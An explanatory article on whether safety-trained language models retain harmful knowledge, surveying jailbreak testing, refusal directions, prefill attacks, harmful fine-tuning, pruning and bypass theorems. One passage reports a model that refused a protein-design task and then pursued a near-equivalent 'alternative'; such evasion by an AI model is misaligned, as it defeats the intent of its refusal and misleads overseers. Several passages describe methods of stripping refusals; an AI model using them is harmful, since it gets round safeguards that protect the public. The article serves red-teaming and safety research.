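# Harmful knowledge hidden in language models, and how jailbreak testing exposes it

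## What harmful knowledge in a language model is and how it gets there

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and companies now also connect them to tools for searching the web and for writing and running software. The text they learn from includes material on weapons, fraud, computer break-ins and abuse, so developers train them before release to refuse requests for help with these. This usually works, but users still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the forbidden answer anyway, and developers employ testers to find those prompts first.

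Jailbreak testing is motivated by a worry that a model's refusals hide harmful knowledge it still has. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) state the strongest form of this worry in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that harmful knowledge from a model's earliest training stays in it permanently, and that later safety work only thinly covers it. How far this is right depends largely on what "harmful knowledge" means, and researchers use the phrase for very different things.

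### From text to weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. Beam, the first model released by the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion of them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An algorithm sets these numbers during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Beam's pretraining repeated this process over 23.8 trillion tokens.

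Training rewards only better prediction and does not separate dangerous text from safe text. To predict the next line of a virology paper well, a model has to encode a fair amount of virology. The weights have no separate part for each document that an engineer could find and delete, because the numbers that store what the model learned from one document are also used for many other things.

Developers can remove harmful text before pretraining starts, which some researchers consider the best way to address the problem at its source. In practice, developers may filter a narrower range of text than an outsider would guess. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text but lists detecting individual harms as future work, so articles about growing viruses presumably stayed in.

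Models can also acquire harmful knowledge after pretraining. Once Beam was pretrained, Reflection trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Over four weeks, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as software engineering, mathematics and science problems. A model that learns to repair programs this way very likely also gets better at breaking them. So a definition of harmful knowledge that covered only what was in the pretraining text would miss much of what current models can do.

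### Refusal, filters and the ways round them

Safety training is later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, though many developers also accept an answer that steers towards something safer. For Beam, Reflection gave one model the company's written safety policy together with a request, and the model produced several candidate answers. A second model removed answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A third model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. Beam's safety version then learned from these examples without being shown the policy. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model passed on a harmful request if it refused or redirected, and on a harmless one if it answered.

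Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the worked examples for that version of the model, and safety tasks had a weight of only 5% in its reinforcement learning. By Reflection's own measure, the finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The method rewards certain replies but includes no check on whether the model could still have given the other reply.

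A model can also refuse a task and still help with something close to it. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release. On one protein-design task, the model began every run with a refusal, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task.

Developers place other protections around the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks the harmful ones. Another protection is monitoring user accounts for patterns of misuse, which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) mention in *FORTRESS*, a set of adversarial test prompts on national security and public safety. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a model do what these safeguards exist to prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a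 single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A red team is the group of people or programs that attack a model, with its developer's permission, to find and fix weaknesses. Each planned attempt is a jailbreak test. Knight and colleagues note that a human tester may spend hours finding a single weakness, which is one reason OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red.

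Jailbreak tests usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge rates as harmful. The result depends heavily on which layer of defense the attack faced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship, reports jailbreak results for the model alone, without the classifiers that stand in front of it in ordinary use. A low rate in that test is evidence about the model's refusals but provides little information about the classifiers.

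Whether an attacker faces the classifiers depends on how the developer releases the model. Astra is a hosted model. Users send text to a service and never get the weights, so the developer can check everything that goes in and out. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it without a classifier, and change it. One such change is harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples that weakens or removes refusal. Reflection defends the release by arguing that outsiders can inspect the model and find its faults, and that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models already in circulation. But anyone who downloads the weights also gets whatever harmful knowledge they contain, and the only protection included is the trained-in refusal.

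### Kinds of harmful knowledge

Latent harmful knowledge is information or skill in a model's weights that could help someone do harm but that the model normally does not express. Here, "knowledge" means that the right prompt or change to the weights would make the model produce something true or something that works, whether or not the model understands it.

Harmful requests cover a wide range of subjects, and a model must have learned quite different things to answer them. Lian and colleagues used 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of test requests, including 67 about computer crime, 65 about misinformation, 65 about illegal activities such as fraud and trafficking, 56 about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and 25 about harassment.

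Some of the harmful knowledge in a language model consists of facts, such as which chemical and biological agents states have used in weapons. Much of this information is in any good library, and on its own it does little to help someone cause harm.

Procedures are more valuable, often because they include what to do when a step fails. To test for this knowledge, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, and then to describe errors for the model to diagnose. The protocols are not available online, so the model is unlikely to have recalled them. Astra got 48.44% of the 156 questions right, while an expert at the 80th percentile got 36.4%.

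The model must have applied something more general, a skill, which here means the ability to work on material that was not in the training text. Examples include writing a convincing fraudulent letter to a particular person and finding the weak point in a program.

Memorised private data is a separate kind of harmful knowledge. A model can reproduce passages it met many times in training, some of which contain names, addresses or account details. Reflection removed duplicate text from Beam's corpus for this reason. The harm falls on an identifiable person, and exploiting the data takes no expertise.

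It is a stretch to call a model's readiness to produce hateful or unethical text knowledge, because people don't need to be taught how to abuse someone. It fits the definition only as a skill, that of writing fluent abuse in any quantity. It also differs from the other kinds because the text itself is harmful as soon as it is written, whereas a weapons procedure, for example, might not work.

### Measuring knowledge when refusal is out of the way

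Safety training makes it harder to measure what knowledge a model contains, because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that lacks the answer. Evaluators can get around this by asking about related topics that do not trigger a refusal, testing a version of the model that does not refuse, or correcting the score afterwards.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to write. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, the question writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, lies next to it or forms one component of it, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled material. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions. The set in more recent use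 has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026): 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in computer security and 408 in chemistry. *ICCU*, like much of the work that uses WMDP, is about unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not show a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The test is also dated, as Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that several already matched or exceeded experts on its biology questions.

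Harder tests followed, and the Virology Capabilities Test is probably the one developers cite most in biology. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed them blind, and the organisers dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment, typically one that has gone wrong, and offers four to ten statements. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks every true statement and no false ones, with no partial credit. Random guessing would get a question right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

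Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions chosen to fit their own specialities, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that they could use the internet. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored the median virologist in February 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%, both higher than every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI reports 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra.

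Open-weight models do not seem to be far behind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores of 52% for Beam and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, compared with 21.1% for experts. But those figures come from the 107 text-only questions of a revised edition and should not be compared with scores on the full test.

SecureBio has a plausible explanation for why models outscore the people who wrote the questions. Each answer in the key reflects what several experts agreed on, and a single virologist knows only part of that. The training text contains traces of what hundreds of specialists have learned, scattered across papers, patents and online forums, and pretraining combines them. If this is right, much of the knowledge did not come from any one dangerous document, and a filter that looks for such documents would have missed it.

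Refusals make the newest scores harder to interpret. For Astra, OpenAI also reports a score of 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The gap is much larger on another set of 60 questions, about practical know-how for making biological threats, where the score is 63.33% as answered and 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. The higher number is an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio often leaves refused questions out instead. But Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of one pathogen test, so its high score there is based on only a few questions, which may not be typical of the test.

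Testing a copy of the model that doesn't refuse avoids this guesswork. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes work with such a "railfree" or "helpful-only" copy, which had no external filters and no learned tendency to refuse. One task was to get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI meant to release refused outright. The railfree copy got the best result SecureBio had seen on that task, although its method was already known and would be awkward to use in practice. This result is among the most direct published evidence of latent harmful knowledge, and testing only the release version would not have revealed that knowledge.

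Models with similar knowledge can also differ in how willing they are to share it. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models a test on practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, for which the reference score for experts is 31%. Beam scored 61% and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%. Reflection then gave the same models 398 high-risk biological requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline. Beam declined 64.6% of them, while GLM-5.2 was among the ten models that declined 35.9% or fewer.

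None of these tests measures danger directly. The Virology Capabilities Test covers standard methods that researchers use every day, and its makers left out material they considered too hazardous. Knight and colleagues add that a developer may not want its safeguards to block such questions. But the scores do show that models, including some whose weights anyone can download, contain expert-level practical knowledge in a field with obvious potential for misuse.

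### Four cases that test the definition

A harmful plan can consist of harmless facts. When Lian and colleagues jailbroke a small Llama 3.1 model and asked it about a crime against infrastructure, it combined ordinary trade knowledge with advice on avoiding damage and covering traces. Each component has honest uses, so no one would remove a subject like pipe-fitting from a model, and a search of the training text for this plan would probably find nothing. The model selected and ordered the facts, so the case falls under skill. A classifier judged the answer harmful, but nobody tried the plan. In 2024, Li and colleagues thought a high-scoring model might be unable to put facts together in this way. The gap between knowing facts and putting them together has since narrowed. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological software from the scientific papers, which required a long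 chain of dependent steps, and recovered on average 82% of the original tools' performance.

A model can also produce harmful information that did not exist anywhere until the model worked it out, such as a security flaw in new code. OpenAI states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on independent tests by the security firm Irregular, the model succeeded in all of the individual challenges on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into fully hardened targets. The model computes such a flaw during the attack, so a search for secrets stored in its weights would not find it. The weights do contain the ability to find flaws, and this ability is latent if the model normally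 declines to use it for attacks.

How much a model can work out depends heavily on the field. OpenAI also ran four tests of biological design on unpublished or held-out laboratory data, for example predicting which coronaviruses would enter which animals' cells. Astra stayed below OpenAI's threshold on all of them. On three of the tests, OpenAI tried a helpful-only copy too, and it did not exceed the threshold either, so refusals do not explain those results. In biology, then, the case for latent knowledge currently rests much more on existing expertise than on an ability to invent new threats.

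In the third case, the user supplies the harmful text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, collected 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories and combined each with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining. They gave all 12,213 combinations to each of nine models. Translation produced harmful output for 51.2% of the passages on average. A professional translators' code of ethics would have required a human to decline many of those jobs. Newer models were not reliably better. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

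That is a failure of the safeguards, but it reveals hardly any latent knowledge. Chu and colleagues scored how closely each harmful answer followed the supplied passage, from 1 to 5, and translations averaged 4.94. When the task made the model draw mainly on its own weights, as in writing new posts on the passage's topic, the harmful share fell to 7.1%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. A more controlled experiment kept the writing task the same and changed only the source the model was permitted to use. It also found that harmful output was easier to get when the model relied on the user's text alone. The definition should exclude whatever the user supplied but include whatever the model added, such as anything it draws from pretraining when asked to extend a passage. The passages came from an uncensored model, and an automatic moderation tool labelled most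 of the answers. The 51.2% is a rate of objectionable text and doesn't show how much of that text would be of practical use to anyone.

The last case is a recipe that sounds fluent and confident but is wrong. Knight and colleagues warn of apparent jailbreak successes in which the model gives fictional locations, or instructions that would lead to no meaningful action. Such an answer shows that the refusal failed, but not that the weights hold the knowledge, and counting it as a success inflates the attack success rate. A developer may still have good reason to block a false recipe, since somebody could get hurt following it. Only an expert can tell a false recipe from a true one, and unlike a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a jailbreak transcript has no answer key that specialists checked beforehand.

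### The argument in six premises

The argument for jailbreak testing as a defence has six premises. The first four describe a danger and the last two describe a remedy. A reader can consistently accept the first four and doubt the last two.

1. The weights of capable models hold harmful knowledge, meaning true information or working skill and more than text that merely looks dangerous.
2. Safety training suppresses this knowledge without removing it.
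3. Attackers can reach it, through jailbreaks on hosted models and also through changes to the weights of open ones.
4. What they reach gives real uplift: they can do more harm with the model than with the other tools and information available to them.
5. Jailbreak testing finds the routes to this knowledge before attackers use them.
6. Developers can turn the findings into stronger safeguards, which hold against more than the particular attacks that the testers happened to try.

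## Why safety training hides harmful knowledge without erasing it

The second of the six premises is that safety training suppresses harmful knowledge without removing it. One reason to believe this is that developers commonly train a model towards an objective that rewards it for declining to give harmful answers, but hardly at all for losing the ability to give them. Most evidence from experiments on the internals of open-weight models also supports the premise, but some recent results suggest that safety training changes more inside a model than "hides" implies.

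### The training objective

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as large as possible:

*average reward − β × divergence from the original model*

The divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. Without this penalty, training tends to produce odd text that happens to score well.

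*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives the best possible result for this objective and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues' work of 2023:

*new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z*

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Z is the sum of the products for all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

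*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. Training cannot change the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the model matches the formula exactly. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

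Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 60% of the time before safety training and refuses the other 40%. The scoring system gives a refusal 8 points more than a compliant answer, and β is 1.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | about 0.0005 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 8 | about 2,981 | about 1,192 | about 0.9995 |

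Compliance falls to about one answer in 2,000. No finite reward could make it zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Widening the gap to 16 points would cut compliance to about one in six million, while raising β to 2 with the original gap would put it at nearly 3%. Whether one in 2,000 is low enough depends on how many times someone can ask. With 2,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one compliant answer is about 63%.

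The formula also multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal rewards by the same factor. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, and an accurate harmful answer was nine times as likely as an inaccurate one before training. Training makes both rare, but the accurate answer is still nine times as likely as the inaccurate one.

This describes the model's outputs and does not by itself show what the weights contain. The formula gives an ideal end point that real training only approaches. The divergence is also averaged over the answers the new model gives, so the content of the one in 2,000 answers that comply barely affects the score. The objective therefore creates almost no pressure either to erase the harmful knowledge or to preserve it. In principle, a model could lose its knowledge of chemistry during safety training and score about as well.

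The formula also leaves out the worked examples that developers usually train on alongside reinforcement learning, as Reflection did for Beam. The objective is an average over the training prompts, so it does not specify how the model should respond to a request phrased unlike any of them. Jailbreaks are often such requests, and Lian and colleagues have tried to prove that a trained-in refusal can always be bypassed. Experiments are needed to find out what safety training does to the knowledge itself.

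### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained counterparts. The comparison used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer, and measured how the two versions' probabilities for the next token differed at each point in the answer. They differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that, which showed that safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

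A model can appear safe just because its answers begin with a refusal. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give the instructions. When they instead supplied the opening of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, which had almost never produced harmful text, the models produced it more than half the time.

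Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the scoring system to penalise.

The objective does not require such shallow training, because an answer that opened harmfully but then turned back and refused could still earn the higher reward. If the original model turned back once in 1,000 such cases, and the scoring system gave these answers the full 8 points, a model that exactly optimized the objective in the example above would turn back about three times in four. Real training falls short of that because answers with harmful openings almost never come up during it.

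Several researchers have made safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression was 3.3 on a logarithmic scale with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the new order. If these are natural logarithms, the ordinary method made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before safety training, and the new order made it about 8,000 times less likely. The ordinary method therefore also had some effect well past the opening.

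*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow safety training to language models' general tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. The paper argues that this tendency can also lead a model to write harmful text later in an answer, even after it has begun to refuse, so a defence that protects only the first few tokens can fail.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it cites the 2024 result as support. In its own design, the model assesses a request and commits to a decision before replying. The changes from training are spread across the assessment and are largest near the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how shallow the safety training of today's leading hosted models is, because they would need to compare versions of each model from before and after that training.

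### Refusal inside the model

The other finding from 2024 concerned the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that moving along one direction in that space corresponds to one concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, for a direction that corresponds to refusal.

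"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that each chat model tested had a direction in its internal activations that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and changed their other abilities little. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

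This is good evidence for the premise, because erasing a direction adds no information about weapons or fraud to a model. Anything accurate in the answers must already have been in the weights. However, Arditi and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful, and nobody checked their accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much real knowledge the answers contained.

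The single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Yet steering a model along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so for many practical purposes they act like a single control.

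At least one newer model appears to have no single direction that can be erased to remove refusal and leave the model usable. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this approach on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Erasing the main candidate direction reversed only 4% of refusals on fresh requests. Erasing a second candidate reversed none, and erasing a third removed refusal in 88% of cases but made the model's output incoherent.

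Brief harmful fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. Microsoft (2026) found this in 15 open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and the loss of refusal spread to kinds of harm that the fine-tuning never covered. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the models about those other subjects, which suggests that they already had whatever knowledge their answers contained.

Recognising that a request is harmful also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal state. Some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing even though its internal state still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal grows stronger as a harmful answer proceeds. The signal is easiest to read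 at the formatting marker that normally opens the model's turn, and inserting that marker partway through an answer made refusals more likely.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, report a seemingly opposite result. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests and found that successful ones lowered the internal signal of harmfulness in most of the models, although a larger drop did not clearly make a jailbreak more effective. The conflict may partly come from where they measured the signal. They took their main reading at the end of the request, close to where Arditi and colleagues had found the decision to refuse, so it may mix the harmfulness and refusal signals. For this reason, they repeated the analysis with an average over the whole request. Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways, and neither result implies that the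 underlying knowledge has gone.

Research on toxic language tests more directly what training leaves behind. Ball and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Lee and colleagues located internal components that produce toxic text, then used preferences between pairs of answers to train a model to avoid producing it. The model learned to bypass those components, but they remained in place, and pushing its internal state back towards them made it produce toxic text again. This is limited evidence about knowledge, since a model needs little expertise to be abusive.

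### The machinery that produces harmful answers

Most of this work examines how a model refuses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead examined which weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). Their method resembles the study of brain injuries, in which a neurologist learns what a region does from what a patient can no longer do.

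The researchers first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. They then scored every weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the model's error on those answers with respect to that weight. The score estimates how the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A negative score means the model would become worse at producing the harmful answers, so the weight supports them. The researchers also scored the weights on ordinary, harmless tasks and spared any that mattered much for those. They set the remaining high-ranking weights to zero.

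This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in the Llama model. Harmfulness scores fell sharply under a range of jailbreaks. When the researchers started the model's answer in a harmful way, the model went back to refusing. If they had also disabled its ability to refuse, it often produced broken text instead of a usable answer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size, or removing the next-ranked weights, did not have this effect.

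The models mostly kept their general abilities. Instruction-following declined the most, and the models became overcautious, for example refusing more harmless questions about financial advice. The researchers do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. Harmful answers depend on these weights and also on the general language ability that every other task uses.

When the team chose which weights to prune using only requests for malicious software, the model also became much worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Overlapping examples do not explain this result, because the team had removed requests that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing. The weights chosen for malicious software and for physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harmful answers and for trivia questions barely overlapped.

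Knowledge of malicious software and knowledge of poisons probably don't sit in the same tiny fraction of the weights. When Orgad and colleagues tried the pruning method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the rest of the model. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and a small amount of harmful fine-tuning largely restored the harmful answers. The researchers conclude that pruning damaged the ability to produce such answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place, which sets pruning apart from unlearning.

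Fine-tuning did not fully restore the models' ability to give harmful answers. Some of the fine-tuned models wrote text that looked like a harmful answer but had no usable content. Some of the knowledge may have been lost, or the fine-tuning may have been too brief to restore access to it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Besides teaching a model to refuse, safety training seems to make the weights behind harmful answers less entangled with the rest of the model. Orgad and colleagues removed increasing numbers of weights from pretrained and safety-trained versions of models, and compared the drop in harmfulness with the loss of accuracy on trivia questions. In the safety-trained versions, harmful answers dropped steeply with little loss of accuracy, while the pretrained versions lost much more general ability before harmful answers went away. The pretrained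 Qwen models were a partial exception, but they already refused some requests, so they had probably had some safety training.

Checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo 3, an open model, show roughly when the change happens. After pretraining, and after training on worked examples, the apparent separation came mostly from refusal and collapsed when the researchers disabled refusal. It persisted only from the next stage on, when the model learned to prefer better answers over worse ones. A version of Mistral that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training showed no separation once refusal was disabled.

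Safety training therefore seems to make harmful answers depend on fewer weights, which are easier to separate from the rest of the model. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general, which would require a controlled experiment. The models they studied are also much smaller than current leading ones, although the separation was stronger in larger models.

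This complicates the second premise more than it refutes it. Safety training seems to reorganise the mechanism behind harmful answers, rather than add a thin layer of refusal over an untouched model, as is commonly imagined. But the mechanism still works, and the safety-trained models in the study produced harmful answers under jailbreaks until the researchers removed its weights.

### Equal refusals, different histories

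If models can retain harmful knowledge while refusing to share it, two models might refuse equally well and still differ in the harmful knowledge they retain. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Both models in each pair received the same safety training, but one was first trained on 1,000 harmful examples. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, the average attack success rate was below 0.5% for every version, so an ordinary safety test could not have told them apart.

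The researchers then examined the models' internal states while the models gave their safe answers. Their tool translates a state from the middle of the network into the 20 vocabulary items, mostly words or parts of words, most strongly associated with it. A separate language model, which was not told which version an item came from, judged whether the item was relevant to the request and what role it played. Items that named a harmful goal or a means to it counted towards the score, but items that only flagged a danger or expressed caution did not. The team repeated this for 800 requests at four points in each answer. Human annotators checked a sample of the relevance judgments and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

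Models with the harmful history scored slightly higher on average at all three sizes. Over the middle and later layers, the average gap was about 0.07 harmful items per list of 20 for the smallest model, 0.11 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the largest, or roughly one extra harmful item in every ten to fifteen lists. The 4-billion-parameter model's widest gap at any layer was only 0.255. In the largest model, the one with the harmful history scored lower in two of the eight categories of harm, computer abuse and abuse aimed at people's identity. The result also depends on the translation method, since a simpler one gave smaller gaps and found essentially none in the smallest model.

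In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues gave both versions the same new harmful training and measured how quickly they began to comply with harmful requests. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history complied with 44.8% of requests, compared with 32.9% for the version without that history. By 1,000 examples the two were almost level. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the early gap was only 4 points, less than the variation between repeated training runs. Earlier harmful training probably leaves something that makes refusal easier to undo, at least at first, but the evidence comes from only three runs per model size.

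The words the tool found also carry little practical danger. Two of the published examples are "credentials" and "phishing", which a model must know to refuse sensibly. Finding such a word inside a model shows that the concept is accessible there, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could carry out the crime. Both models in each pair had the same pretraining, so the gap measures what the additional harmful examples left behind, not how much harmful knowledge from pretraining survives safety training, which is the subject of the second premise.

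The experiment also differs from how companies build models today. Qwen1.5 dates from 2024, and the largest version in the study has about a seventieth as many weights as Beam. Developers do not normally train a model on a concentrated set of harmful examples before its safety training, and the harmful text in pretraining data is ordinarily scattered among trillions of harmless tokens.

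## Formal arguments that a trained-in refusal can always be bypassed

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that safety training cannot make a model immune to jailbreaks. Such a proof would support the third premise, that attackers can reach the suppressed knowledge, without testing each new model. But "attackers can always bypass a refusal" could mean that a successful prompt exists, that someone could find one with realistic effort and resources, or that the prompt would still get a harmful answer from a deployed system with classifiers and account monitoring. The published theorems address only whether such a prompt exists, and they depend on assumptions that real models may not meet.

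It is easy to show that refusals sometimes fail, since even the model in the earlier worked example complied about once in 2,000 tries. The theorems are meant to prove the stronger claim that some prompts make harmful answers likely.

### The argument from uncovered inputs

Lian and colleagues start from the premise that safety training uses far fewer inputs than pretraining. Pretraining text comes in every format found online, while safety training mostly uses requests written as conversations. Many inputs that a model could handle after pretraining are therefore "uncovered", meaning nothing like them appeared in safety training.

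Their next step concerns how training changes the weights. An input that never appears in safety training contributes nothing to the adjustments made during it. Lian and colleagues conclude that safety training has no effect on the model's answers to such inputs. For a covered input, they give the probability of an answer as:

*new probability = original probability × exp(A − γD) ÷ Z*

A is the safety reward for the answer, and D measures how far the model has departed from its pretrained version. γ and Z have the same roles as β and Z in the previous section. For an uncovered input, the safety reward drops out:

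*new probability = original probability × exp(−γD)*

The only training term left is the one that holds the model close to its pretrained version. (This formula also lacks a Z, so the probabilities add up to less than one unless D is zero.) From this, Lian and colleagues derive a minimum risk:

*risk on an uncovered input ≥ ½ × (R − γ × Δ × Ω), or zero if the bracket is negative*

R is the pretrained model's risk, roughly its chance of giving a harmful answer. Δ is an upper limit on how far training has moved the weights, and Ω measures how sensitive D is to changes in the weights. The product γ × Δ × Ω is a drift term that allows for how much the model may have changed.

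If R is 0.6 and the drift term is 0.2, the risk is at least 0.2. If the drift term is 0.6 or more, the minimum is zero and the theorem gives no information. Lian and colleagues do not estimate R, Δ or Ω for any model, even in their supplement, so nobody can tell which case applies to a real model. The factor of ½ appears in the last line of the proof without a derivation, and it limits the guaranteed risk to half of R. With Qi and colleagues' figure of 68.6% for the pretrained Llama 2 as R, the theorem would guarantee a risk of about 34% if the drift term were zero, and less otherwise.

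Safety training surely covers only some inputs, but the same is true of nearly everything a model learns. A model trained on a tiny fraction of all possible sums can still get new ones right.

The weak step is the claim that the safety reward drops out. A model uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment made for one request can change its answers to requests that training never included. In Microsoft's fine-tuning experiments, for example, harmful training on some subjects also removed refusals on others. The proof shows that uncovered inputs do not contribute to safety training, but not that safety training leaves the answers to them unchanged. The theorem assumes that refusals don't carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and whether they do is much of what researchers disagree about.

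The theorem relies heavily on this assumption, as an extreme case shows. Lian and colleagues allow γ to be zero, which means training has no penalty for departing from the original model. The drift term is then also zero, and the theorem guarantees that half the original risk remains however far training has moved the weights. But training without a penalty could damage a model so badly that it produced only gibberish, which would not help anyone do harm.

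The theorem also doesn't support the paper's claim that harmful knowledge is "indelible". Its guarantee no longer holds when the drift term is large, so it doesn't rule out removing the risk with a big enough change to the weights.

### The attack on 23 models

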